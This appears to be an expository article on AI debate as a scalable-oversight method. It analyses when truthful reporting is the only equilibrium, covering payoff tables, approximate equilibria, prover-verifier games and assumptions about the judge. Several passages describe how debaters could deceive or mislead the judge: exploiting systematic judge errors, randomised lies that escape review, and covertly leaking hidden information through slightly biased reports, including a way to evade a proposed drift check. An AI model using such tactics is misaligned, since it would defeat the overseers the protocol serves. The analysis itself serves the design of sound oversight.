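# When truthful reporting is the only equilibrium of an AI debate protocol

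## What a debate protocol is and why a single truthful equilibrium matters

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their overseers cannot answer or cannot check without help. Two AI systems, called debaters, argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a machine standing in for one. The judge's verdict determines the debaters' rewards, and training on those rewards shapes what the systems answer and how they argue. The debate protocol is the set of rules for who speaks when, what the debaters may say, what the judge checks, and how the verdict determines rewards. Debate is part of scalable oversight, a field that aims to keep human supervision accurate as AI systems take on work too large or too hard for people to inspect.

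Code review shows how a debate might go. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes large pull requests, which are bundles of proposed changes to a program. A human expert could read each one in full, but only slowly, so a second AI system reviews the code. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function on that input and maintains that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, a call to an outside library, claiming that the library does not behave as the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version. The judge can then check which version the production system runs.

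The judge never reads the pull request, which makes the method both attractive and risky. The judge can learn something about the code from the version number only if the reviewer chose to attack a real weakness and the coder chose to give the best reply available.

### The 2018 proposal

The idea of AI debate comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI. In the basic game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning, so one side's gain is always the other's loss.

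Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches or the weather in February. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path down it. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to her first answer. The hope is that when both sides choose their moves well, the one path is good evidence about the whole tree. This depends on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

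To study how much debate can help a weak judge, "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can decide the problems in the class P. If one AI system can give it a proof to check, it can decide the problems in NP, where every "yes" answer has a short proof that is easy to verify. Debate adds a second AI system as an opponent. Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and the judge computes a verdict H(q, x, y) from the question q and both statements. Alice can be sure of winning exactly when there is some x such that the verdict is "yes" for every y. Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for every" to this condition and lets the judge decide harder problems. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's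 length, the judge can decide the problems in PSPACE, which are all those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The paper's theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, a designer can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play by the debaters gives the right answer.

For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob again points to the bad part, and after about n rounds they are disputing a single number, which the judge tests for primality. With n = 60, the range holds more than a quintillion numbers, but the judge does only some additions and subtractions and one primality test. Alice's best policy is to state the true total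 at the start, because then Bob has no winning reply.

Irving and colleagues call these arguments analogies, and they do not expect practical machine learning to cover all of PSPACE. The theorem leans on two generous assumptions. The judge is an algorithm that somebody picked to suit the problem and that never errs, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. (Without unlimited power a dishonest debater may win with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate.)

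### Players, strategies and equilibria

Game theory supplies the vocabulary for "optimal play". *Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar, 2023) defines a game by its players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs that depend on the strategies everyone has chosen. In a debate, the players are the two debaters. A strategy is a complete plan for how to answer each question and how to respond to anything the opponent might say. A trained model amounts to one such plan. A strategy may also be mixed, meaning that the player randomises. The judge is usually not a player, because the judge's behaviour is part of the rules.

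A game is zero-sum when the players' payoffs always add up to zero. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value V, which means the first player can guarantee an average payoff of at least V whatever the opponent does, and the second can guarantee at least −V. In rock-paper-scissors V is 0, and a player guarantees it by choosing each move with probability 1/3.

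A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are in equilibrium if both choose evenly at random among the three moves. If both always play rock, they are not in equilibrium, because either could switch to paper and win. A zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but they all give the same expected payoff, called the value of the game.

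In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) make debates much easier to analyse by treating the arguing that follows the debaters' commitment to their answers as a zero-sum game with its own value. A debater choosing an answer can then ignore the individual arguments and consider only the expected result of defending that answer against each answer the opponent might give. These expected results form a small table of payoffs.

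### A game with two answers

The smallest such table describes a game with two possible answers, one true and one false. Each debater picks an answer without seeing the other's choice. If they pick the same answer, both get 0. If they differ, they argue, the judge sides with the true answer with probability p, and the winner takes 1 from the loser. A debater who tells the truth against a liar therefore expects p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1. The first debater's expected payoffs are as follows, and the second's are the negatives of these.

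| | Second debater: true answer | Second debater: false answer |
|---|---|---|
| First debater: true answer | 0 | 2p − 1 |
| First debater: false answer | 1 − 2p | 0 |

To cover mixed strategies as well, let the first debater tell the truth with probability a and the second with probability b. True meets false with probability a(1 − b), and false meets true with probability (1 − a)b. The first debater's expected payoff is then

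(2p − 1) × [a(1 − b) − (1 − a)b] = (2p − 1)(a − b).

The outcome depends on the sign of 2p − 1. When p is above 1/2, this is positive, so each debater gains by telling the truth more often, whatever the other does. Telling the truth is therefore a dominant strategy, which is more than an equilibrium requires. The only equilibrium is for both debaters to always tell the truth, because a debater who sometimes lies could do better by lying less. With p = 0.7, a truthful debater facing a liar expects to gain 0.4 per debate.

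At p = 1/2 the payoff is 0 whatever the debaters do. Neither debater can gain by changing strategy, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, including both always telling the truth and both always lying. When p is below 1/2, each debater gains by lying more often, so the only equilibrium is for both to always lie.

These cases are all plausible. Irving and colleagues mention a coin flip that the judge never sees, where debate is useless and p is 1/2 if the judge has no other evidence. They also worry about false statements that the judge already believes. The honest debater may then need premises that both debaters know are true but the judge rejects, and p can fall below 1/2.

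The value of p also varies from question to question within a protocol, so a good average can hide bad cases. In the 2018 experiment, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. One debater had to defend the correct digit and the other a wrong one. The honest side won on 88.9% of the images, whereas the judge alone, given six random pixels, was right on 59.4%. On the rest of the images, some wrong answer beat the correct one, and the classifier was especially prone to misjudging a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The experimenters decided which debater would lie, but a debater that could choose its answer and recognise those images would do best to lie on exactly those.

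A similar threshold appears in the richer model of *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026). Debaters answer in turn, each having heard the earlier answers, and then present evidence to a judge who doesn't account for their having selected it. Each debater mainly wants the judge to pick its answer, but also has a slight preference about whether the judge ends up right or wrong. With two debaters, two possible answers and a long enough debate, both debaters tell the truth if it is the easier side to argue and lie if it is the harder side, whichever way that slight preference goes. With a third debater, the preference determines whether they tell the truth, because an odd number of debaters always produces a larger camp, which wins regardless of which side is easier to argue.

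### What the payoffs hide

In the two-answer game, the equilibrium payoff is 0 whether p is above, at or below 1/2. The debaters' average rewards during training will therefore be the same whether both systems have become honest or both have learned to lie. The transcripts may not help much either. When both debaters give the same false answer, they have nothing to dispute, and a judge who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether they are agreeing on a lie or on the truth.

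This holds beyond the small example. Any two-player zero-sum game with interchangeable roles has value 0, because whatever one player could guarantee, the other could too. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, even when the players' roles differ, so payoffs cannot distinguish a truthful equilibrium from an untruthful one in the same game.

Giving the debaters different roles can make the payoff informative about whether the conditions for honesty hold. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, one debater breaks its answer down into supporting claims and the other assigns probabilities to them. The first debater must be able to settle the supporting claims it chooses, and small changes in their probabilities must not have a large effect on whether its answer holds. If it cannot break its answers down in this way, its expected payoff falls below a known threshold.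 An overseer can therefore learn from the payoff whether training has worked, which is not possible in the two-answer game.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Honesty is an equilibrium of this protocol" could mean that a truthful equilibrium exists or that every equilibrium is truthful. People may also take it to mean that training will bring the debaters to a truthful equilibrium. These are separate claims, and the first alone gives little assurance of honesty, because when p = 1/2, two liars are in equilibrium just as two honest debaters are.

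An overseer turns to debate because they cannot check the answers directly, which means that they also cannot look at a pair of trained debaters and see which equilibrium the pair has landed in. What they might have is evidence that training has settled down, with neither debater still finding ways to do better against the other. To get from "training has settled" to "the answers are correct", they need to know that every equilibrium is truthful. Knowing that one truthful equilibrium exists would leave them hoping that training happened to find it. (The converse worry, that all equilibria might be truthful only because there are none, does not arise in finite games, which always have at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.)

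Some of the theoretical work builds this requirement into its definitions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a protocol succeeds if every equilibrium leads the answering debater to be right on almost all questions, and Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting only if the condition holds for each Nash equilibrium. The PSPACE theorem also meets the standard in its idealised setting, where one side of each debate has a strategy that guarantees a win. All equilibria have the same value, so that side wins in every one. For debates with human judges, Irving and colleagues could only hope that all Nash equilibria would be honest. The question is still open in general. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, includes among its problems how varied and stable the equilibria are when AI systems choose what information to reveal.

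Even if a protocol has a truthful equilibrium, training may not reach it. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one starts lying again and wins. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that most theory assumes the debaters already know how the judge will rule. In training they have to learn this, and they may fail to find a winning honest strategy that exists.

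Both problems appear in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which outlines the argument a developer would have to make before relying on a system trained this way. It lists as separate claims that training has reached an approximate equilibrium and that the system makes few mistakes in approximate equilibria. "Approximate" matters because real training stops while small gains remain. Suppose it stops once neither debater could gain more than 0.02 by changing strategy. In the two-answer game, a debater who tells the truth with probability a could gain (2p − 1)(1 − a) by always telling it. With p = 0.9, training can therefore stop only if each debater is truthful at least 97.5% of the time. With p = 0.55, the figure is 80%. With p = 0.51, there is no lower limit, so training could stop with two debaters who always lie, even though the only exact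 equilibrium is for both to tell the truth.

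## Choosing the equilibrium concept and testing for untruthful equilibria

To show that every equilibrium of a protocol is truthful, a designer has to specify the game the debaters are playing, what counts as an equilibrium, and what must be true in each equilibrium. Kovařík and Carey's general model of debate makes these choices explicit.

### The formal debate game

The model separates what a designer can choose from what is fixed. The fixed part includes a set of possible worlds, a probability distribution from which chance draws the actual world, the possible questions and answers, and a function τ that measures how far an answer is from the truth. For a yes-or-no question, τ can be 0 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one. The fixed part also includes the experiments available to the judge, each of which narrows down which world is actual. In the code-review debate, a world is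 a complete state of the code, the library and the production server. Looking up the version number is an experiment that rules out every world in which the server runs a different version.

The designer chooses the question, the permitted answers, the language of the debate, which arguments are legal at each point, and when the debate ends. The designer also decides how the transcript determines the judge's experiment, and how the transcript and the experiment's result determine the payoffs.

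1. Chance draws a world, and both debaters see it along with the question.
2. The debaters choose their answers simultaneously.
3. They take turns making arguments until the ending rule applies.
4. The judge picks one experiment in light of the transcript and performs it.
5. One debater receives a payoff u between −1 and 1, and the other receives −u.
6. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome, with ties broken at random.

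The judge's habits enter through the rules, so replacing a patient judge with a hasty one changes the game.

A protocol is "truth-promoting" in this model if, in every world and every Nash equilibrium, every transcript that could occur ends in an outcome with τ = 0. A looser version allows an error of up to ε, and another averages the error over worlds and transcripts. The choice matters in practice because a protocol that gives the wrong answer to one yes-or-no question in a thousand fails the strict version but has an average error of only 0.001.

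The assumption that both debaters see the whole world is a strong idealisation. Kovařík and Carey sketch extensions in which each debater sees only part of it, or one hears the other's answer before choosing its own. They also allow for dangerous experiments, which can bypass the debate and set the payoffs directly.

### Five kinds of equilibrium

Nash equilibrium is one of several equilibrium concepts a designer could use. These concepts differ in when the debaters commit to a plan and what the debaters have to know.

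| Equilibrium | When the debaters commit | What they need to know | What it means for every equilibrium to be truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Both at once, each to a complete plan | The opponent's plan, or enough experience of it to have adapted | No two plans that are best replies to each other give a false verdict |
| Subgame-perfect | Move by move | Everything that has happened so far | The same, but only for plans that remain best after every possible transcript |
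| Perfect Bayesian | Move by move | Their own evidence, with beliefs about the opponent's | The same, for every set of beliefs that could support an equilibrium |
| Stackelberg | The leader first, then the follower | The follower knows the leader's plan, and the leader anticipates the reply | No plan that is best for the leader gives a false verdict |
| Dominant-strategy | In any order | Nothing about the opponent | No untruthful plan is at least as good as every alternative against every opponent |

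Nash equilibrium doesn't require players to respond optimally in situations that never arise in equilibrium. Suppose a certain lie would lower Alice's payoff by 1 against Bob's best reply and by 0.1 against a lazy one. Either reply deters her, so the lazy reply can be part of a Nash equilibrium. If Alice then tells the lie by accident, Bob gains little from exposing it with the lazy reply. Subgame perfection requires the best reply to every statement, including those that nobody should make.

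Perfect Bayesian equilibrium suits debates in which the debaters have private evidence. Each debater updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule when the other speaks, but the rule is undefined after a statement that had probability zero. Different beliefs after such a statement can support different equilibria, so proving uniqueness requires ruling out more cases. This problem doesn't arise in Kovařík and Carey's basic game because both debaters observe the state of the world.

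In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower responds to the leader's entire plan, as if one model's weights were frozen while the other trained against it. Committing first can hurt a leader who cannot randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who must commit to a single move loses every time, but one who can commit to choosing each move with equal probability breaks even on average. In finite zero-sum games where players can randomise freely, the leader's best plans are exactly the plans it could use in a Nash equilibrium.

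The order in which the debaters commit to their strategies matters when they cannot randomise freely, or when one of them can work out a good reply only after the other's strategy is fixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a Stackelberg equilibrium for the second reason. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) instead obtain a dominant-strategy guarantee, which they consider much easier to train for.

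### Why a dominant honest strategy is not enough

A dominant strategy has to do at least as well as the alternatives, which leaves room for ties. Consider a question with one true answer and two false ones. A truthful opponent always exposes the crude lie. The slippery lie leaves the judge tossing a coin, whatever the rival answer is. The first debater's expected payoffs are:

| | Second: truth | Second: slippery lie | Second: crude lie |
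|---|---|---|---|
| First: truth | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First: slippery lie | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First: crude lie | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Truth is the only dominant strategy here, because it never does worse than either lie and does better against the crude one. But there is also a Nash equilibrium in which both debaters tell the slippery lie, since neither gains by switching, and the judge then always gets a false answer.

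Economists know this problem from the design of auctions and voting rules. Suppose two bidders value a painting at 10 and 6, and the higher bidder wins but pays the other's bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Yet if the bidder who values the painting at 6 bids 20 and the other bids 0, the painting goes to the bidder who values it less, and neither can gain by changing their bid. The winner pays nothing, and the loser would have to pay 20 for something worth 10.

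Saijo, Sjostrom and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, ask for rules that give the right outcome both in dominant strategies and in every Nash equilibrium. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes this as substantially stronger than making honesty dominant. An intermediate condition is that every equilibrium in dominant strategies gives the right outcome. A rule for sharing network capacity in *Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation* (2019) meets that condition but may still have Nash equilibria with worse outcomes. Saijo and colleagues also cite auction and public-choice experiments in which very few people revealed their true values, even though doing so was a dominant strategy.

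### A test for untruthful equilibria

Two conditions are enough to exclude untruthful equilibria from a zero-sum protocol. Let Alice be the debater who answers the question and Bob her opponent. Write u(a, b) for Alice's expected payoff when she follows plan a and he follows plan b, so that Bob's payoff is −u(a, b). For now, a plan is honest if it always gives the right answer and dishonest otherwise. For some number v, suppose that:

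- Completeness: Alice has an honest plan a* with u(a*, b) ≥ v for every plan b.
- Soundness: for every dishonest plan a, Bob has a reply b′ with u(a, b′) < v.

Then Alice is honest in every Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose that (a, b) is an equilibrium in which she is dishonest. She can't gain by switching to a*, so

u(a, b) ≥ u(a*, b) ≥ v.

Bob can't gain by switching to b′, which means that b′ would not lower Alice's payoff:

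u(a, b) ≤ u(a, b′) < v.

These inequalities contradict each other, so no such equilibrium exists. The same argument works for a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader. If Bob also chooses an answer, the designer has to run the test for him too.

Bob's reply can be different for each dishonest plan. This makes soundness easier to satisfy than if one reply had to defeat them all, but Bob has to adapt to the plan he faces.

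A critic can also use the test to show that a finite game with randomisation has an untruthful equilibrium, by finding one dishonest plan that guarantees Alice as much as her best honest plan. The slippery lie is such a plan, because both it and her best honest plan guarantee 0.

### Approximate equilibria and the payoff gap

To cover the approximate equilibria at which training stops, soundness needs a margin. Suppose Bob can hold every dishonest plan to at most v − g, where g is the payoff gap. If neither debater can gain more than α by changing plans, a dishonest equilibrium has to satisfy

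v − α ≤ u(a, b) ≤ v − g + α.

Every approximate equilibrium is truthful when 2α is less than the payoff gap g. The factor is 2 because Alice may be passing up a gain of α from honesty while Bob passes up a gain of α from exposing her. If their tolerances differ, the sum of the two tolerances must be less than g.

For example, suppose Alice can guarantee herself a payoff of 0.30 by being honest, and Bob can hold her to 0.20 under any dishonest plan, so g is 0.10. With α = 0.04, Alice's payoff in a dishonest equilibrium would have to be at least 0.26 and at most 0.24, which is impossible. With α = 0.05, the following game has a dishonest equilibrium.

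| | Bob lazy | Bob thorough |
|---|---|---|
| Alice honest | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Alice dishonest | 0.25 | 0.20 |

If Alice is dishonest and Bob is lazy, each could gain exactly 0.05 by changing strategy. If training is allowed to stop when neither can gain more than 0.05, it could stop there, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

One complication is that a plan that lies once in a million questions earns almost exactly what an honest plan earns, and no fixed gap separates them. A designer therefore has to tolerate some error rate, or let the gap grow with the error rate. Suppose Bob can hold a plan that is wrong on a fraction e of questions to v − ce + η, where c measures how heavily errors count and η allows for Bob's imperfect replies. The same two inequalities then give

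e ≤ (2α + η) / c.

With c = 0.5, α = 0.02 and η = 0.01, Alice is wrong on at most 10% of questions. This is how Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that their protocol's equilibria are truthful.

In the two-answer game with p = 0.9, c is 0.8 and η is 0. For α = 0.02, the formula guarantees that a debater tells the truth at least 95% of the time, whereas the direct calculation gave 97.5%. The general bound is looser because it allows for Bob's carelessness, but in the two-answer game Alice's gain from honesty is the same whatever Bob does.

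A positive gap may still be too small to use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a debate that splits each claim into q subclaims over d rounds, with a critic who can only guess which subclaim contains the flaw. The gap is 1/qᵈ. With ten subclaims and six rounds, only about one debate in a million would expose the flaw. The guarantee would apply only if training brought both debaters to within half a millionth of their best payoff.

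### Randomised lies and missing equilibria

A soundness check needs to cover randomized lies as well as fixed ones. Suppose a coder hides a bug in one of ten modules and the reviewer has time to challenge only one. The coder loses 1 if the reviewer picks the right module and wins 1 otherwise, while an honest coder gets 0.5 whatever the reviewer does. For any fixed hiding place, the reviewer has a reply that holds the coder to −1, which is 1.5 below the honest payoff. But if the coder picks the module at random, the reviewer finds the bug only one time in ten, whichever module they challenge. The coder then has a guaranteed expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is better than the honest payoff, so no equilibrium is honest.

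The soundness condition therefore has to cover every randomised plan in which Alice lies more often than the designer will tolerate, including plans that mix lies with honest answers. Bob's reply can depend on the probabilities in Alice's plan but not on the random outcome. This is the relevant case for language models, which normally produce text by random sampling.

The game may have no equilibrium, in which case a proof that "every equilibrium is truthful" would be correct but useless. Finite games are guaranteed to have a Nash equilibrium only if the players can randomise. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has none without randomisation. If a strategy has to be a single model of a given size, there may be no such model that behaves like a random mixture of two others, so the guarantee may not apply. A Stackelberg equilibrium always exists when each side has finitely many plans, because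 the leader can work out the follower's best reply to each of its own plans and choose the one with the best result.

If the strategies are restricted, the test's honest plan a* must be one that Alice can carry out, and each exposing reply b′ must be one that Bob can carry out. Training by small adjustments raises a similar difficulty. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) defines a local Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing its model's parameters within a limited region. If a* or b′ lies outside that region, an untruthful local equilibrium can survive even though the protocol passes the test.

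### When the judge learns too

The proof also relies on the game being zero-sum, which means Bob always benefits from lowering Alice's payoff. The game as a whole is no longer zero-sum if the judge becomes a player, for example when a developer keeps training a judge model alongside the debaters.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyses a game between an untrusted prover and a verifier that learns to judge its claims. The verifier tries to answer correctly, while the prover tries to get a "yes" whether or not that is right. In one task, the verifier has to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends coordinates, and a good verifier looks at that spot and says "yes" only if the plus is there.

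If both sides choose their strategies at the same time, before seeing the image, this sensible arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover, because the prover then has no reason to send useful messages and the verifier has no reason to start reading what it sends. Letting the prover commit first is worse, because the verifier will make the best use of any information in the messages, so the prover does best to send messages that carry none.

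The verifier needs to commit first, before it sees the image. It can then commit to checking the coordinates, knowing that the prover's best response is to send correct ones whenever there is a plus. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this version are exactly the arrangements that are complete (some prover can always convince the verifier of a true "yes") and sound (no prover can convince it of a false one).

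Hammond and Adam-Day show that the exact match between equilibria and complete and sound arrangements relies on restricting the strategies open to both the prover and the verifier. With looser restrictions, an arrangement may be an equilibrium without being complete and sound, or the reverse. They recover a version of the match by scoring both sides on the worst case instead of the average. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) studies a game where a translator model presents a separate solver's work. It also has the verifier commit first, and proves that every resulting equilibrium is complete and sound.

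For debate, this is a reason to fix the judge's behaviour before training the debaters, because a fixed judge has in effect committed first. If the judge keeps adapting, a proof about the two debaters' zero-sum game no longer covers the whole system.

### Unique verdicts, answers and arguments

Even when every equilibrium is truthful, the debaters may not behave the same way in all of them. The judge's verdict, the debaters' answers and their arguments can each be the same in every equilibrium or differ between equilibria.

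If the protocol assigns sides, as in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, one debater has to argue for a falsehood, so the designer can require at most that the correct side wins in every equilibrium. If the debaters choose their own answers, the designer can also require that both give the true answer. Requiring a unique equilibrium answer isn't enough. Kovařík and Carey find that when a judge hears only a limited number of independent pieces of evidence, there is exactly one equilibrium answer, and it can be wrong because of evidence the judge didn't hear.

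The arguments are usually the least constrained. There may be many sound arguments for the same true answer, and a payoff based on the verdict is the same for all of them.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies what a debater could do with this freedom. In its model, a debater has a task objective Φ, such as winning, and a latent objective Ψ, some other effect of the exchange. The debater maximises Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight on the latent objective, but can use only strategies that keep its expected task performance above a set level. For example, a judge might have to decide whether a bridge is unsafe, while the debater also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debater can win by choosing accurate evidence of danger that also points to poor maintenance.

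Correct answers can carry extra information. Suppose a program has to find any one marked entry in a long list, and a hidden fact determines whether a quarter or three quarters of the marked entries are in the second half. The program tries entries at random until it finds a marked one, so its answer is always correct and its average running time is the same in both cases. But its answer comes from the second half with probability 1/4 in one case and 3/4 in the other. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, one answer reveals about 0.19 bits of information about the hidden fact. A program that knew the fact could reveal more by favouring one half in its search.

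The main result concerns a debate about a computation with T steps, some of them random. At each step, a debater reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and the protocol draws the bit using that probability. The opponent makes its own estimate and can challenge the report. A challenge ends the debate, and the judge rules against the debater if a fresh sample differs from the report by at least 1/(4d). Here d is about 150K, where K measures how strongly errors in individual steps affect the final result. To leak a hidden yes-or-no fact, the debater shifts every report up by Δ if the fact is true and down by Δ if it is false.

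Holland and colleagues prove that when Δ is below 1/(16d) and the opponent is honest, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs "yes". The information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it levels off at a substantial share of what there is to reveal. The square appears because telling a slightly biased coin from one biased the other way takes roughly 1/Δ² tosses. A larger Δ reveals the fact sooner but makes the debater more likely to lose to a challenge.

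The numbers are less alarming for short debates. With K = 1, the largest shift covered by the guarantee is 1/2400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Δ²T then reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, although each step is a single bit of a computation, not a turn in a conversation. The disclosure result also assumes that no step is close to certain and that the judge starts out unsure of the hidden fact. Holland and colleagues derive the tradeoff mathematically and do not train any debaters, so it is not yet known whether real systems would exploit it.

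A larger payoff gap would not solve this problem. If the latent objective is worth at most m to Alice, she will give up at most m of her debate payoff to pursue it. The verdict therefore remains truthful as long as m plus Bob's tolerance is less than the gap. But the gap only separates honest answers from dishonest ones, so it gives Alice no reason to prefer one winning honest argument to another.

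Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a persistent drift over the last W steps, as well as a single bad report. An honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater with a steady shift of 1/(d√W) or more wins at most 1 time in 150. The check catches shifts that were previously safe only if the window exceeds 256 steps, and longer windows mean more work for the judge. It detects drift in one direction, so a debater could still get information past it by alternating the direction of its shifts in a prearranged pattern. Holland and colleagues claim only that the check limits the strategy they studied.

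Hammond and Adam-Day try a more general approach, based on zero-knowledge proofs from cryptography. They add a simulator, which is given the right answer but never interacts with the prover, and penalise the prover if the simulator can't produce similar transcripts. If it can, the verifier has learned nothing from the exchange beyond the answer. In a small experiment on comparing graphs, less extra information tended to leak as the penalty increased. Ordinary debate lacks this zero-knowledge property, and adding it would be a drawback for an overseer who also hopes to learn from the debate why the answer is right.

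## What the judge must be able to check

The test for untruthful equilibria requires that Bob can expose every dishonest plan. He can do so only if the judge reacts correctly to what he says, so every guarantee depends on an assumption about the judge. The table ranks the common assumptions from strongest to weakest. A defeater is a reply that leads the judge to reject the preceding argument.

| Assumption about the judge | Example from the code-review debate | What follows |
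|---|---|---|
| Checks any claim | Can establish whether the whole pull request is correct | Debate is useful only for saving time |
| Checks any single final claim | Can look up which version the production system runs | The correct side wins in every equilibrium, if the debaters can find the right moves |
| Recognises a defeater once a debater states it | Sees that a version mismatch undermines the documentation | Honesty is the only equilibrium if arguments end in time, and otherwise may be one of many |
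| Is right more often than not | Sides with the truth 60% of the time on every question | Honesty is the only equilibrium of the two-answer game |
| Is wrong in systematic ways | Always trusts official documentation, even when it is out of date | Lying pays wherever the errors favour it |

### Checking one final claim

The judge in the PSPACE theorem only has to settle the claim the debate ends on. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how little such a judge needs to read. They count the bits the judge reads in the question and transcript combined, and ignore how much the debaters write.

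The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes log₂ s bits for a circuit with s gates, and three more bits for the gate's two inputs and its output. With a trillion gates, the total is about 43 bits.

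If Alice's answer is right, she can write a record with no faulty gate. If her answer is wrong, her record must contain either a faulty gate or an output that contradicts her answer, and Bob can point to it. The correct side can therefore always force a win, so it wins in every equilibrium.

More generally, for a question n bits long, the number of reads debate needs grows only in proportion to log n. This holds for every problem in PSPACE, even if the judge also gets a fixed hint for each question length. The judge can't do much better. Each bit has two possible values, so a judge making ℓ reads has fewer than 2^ℓ different positions it could ever read, and a judge who might need any of n bits must make at least log₂ n reads. For a million-bit question, that is 20. The paper gives "around 20" as sufficient for a question of this length however complex the computation, but 20 is the minimum,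 and the paper's own method takes about 43 reads if the circuit has n² gates. Choosing at random which bits to read would save at most about three reads, even for a judge who may err a third of the time.

The judge's reliability matters more because the judge reads so little. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a false output from just one gate in a circuit of a trillion. If that gate affects the result, Alice can falsify its output, compute everything after it correctly, and arrive at a false answer. Bob can name the faulty gate, but the judge will still rule for Alice.

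Li and colleagues also have the judge evaluate a single final claim, but their protocol requires that whenever a debater splits a claim into smaller ones, people can verify that correct answers to the smaller claims would settle the larger one. People may reject valid splits that are hard to follow, as long as they accept most of the obviously valid ones. Li and colleagues model human judgement as a black box that returns a fixed answer to each question, which also limits how efficient any such protocol can be.

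### Recognising a defeater

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski starts from a judge who is easier to fool. He imagines a person who uses an AI system to plan a delivery route and approves, without checking the distance, any route the system describes as "democratic" or "peaceful". Demski assumes that people can correct such errors once someone explains them well enough.

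Demski's main assumption is that every bad argument has a defeater. The defeater may also be a bad argument, in which case it has its own defeater, and so on. He adapts this from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome violates human values, there is always some way to explain to people why it does. Demski asks what it would even mean for an argument to be indescribably bad.

One commenter points out that, besides being given a description, the judge must be able to see that it fits the argument in question. For example, a judge may understand what a biased sample is and still fail to recognise that a particular survey has one.

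Demski's protocol scores each statement separately. One debater makes a proposal, and the two then take turns until neither has more to say or a random stopping rule ends the debate. After each turn, the judge evaluates the new statement as if nobody will defeat it. A debater who convincingly defeats the previous statement gets 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0.

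In his example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person might have to move somewhere that bans pets, and recommends doughnuts for the office. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, and the second concedes. Each has defeated the other once, so both finish with a score of −1.

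### When a lie pays

Suppose a debater has run out of honest replies and can either concede, for 0 points, or tell a convincing lie. Let r be the probability that the opponent goes on to defeat the lie. The lie is then worth

1 − 2r,

which is positive whenever r is below 1/2. What happens later can't make the lie worse than this, because the debater can always concede on its next turn at no further cost.

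For r to be high, the opponent has to find a defeater, choose to use it, convince the judge, and get another turn. If the debate stops with probability 0.1 after each turn, and the opponent would defeat 55% of lies if given another turn, r is only 0.495 and the debater still does better by lying.

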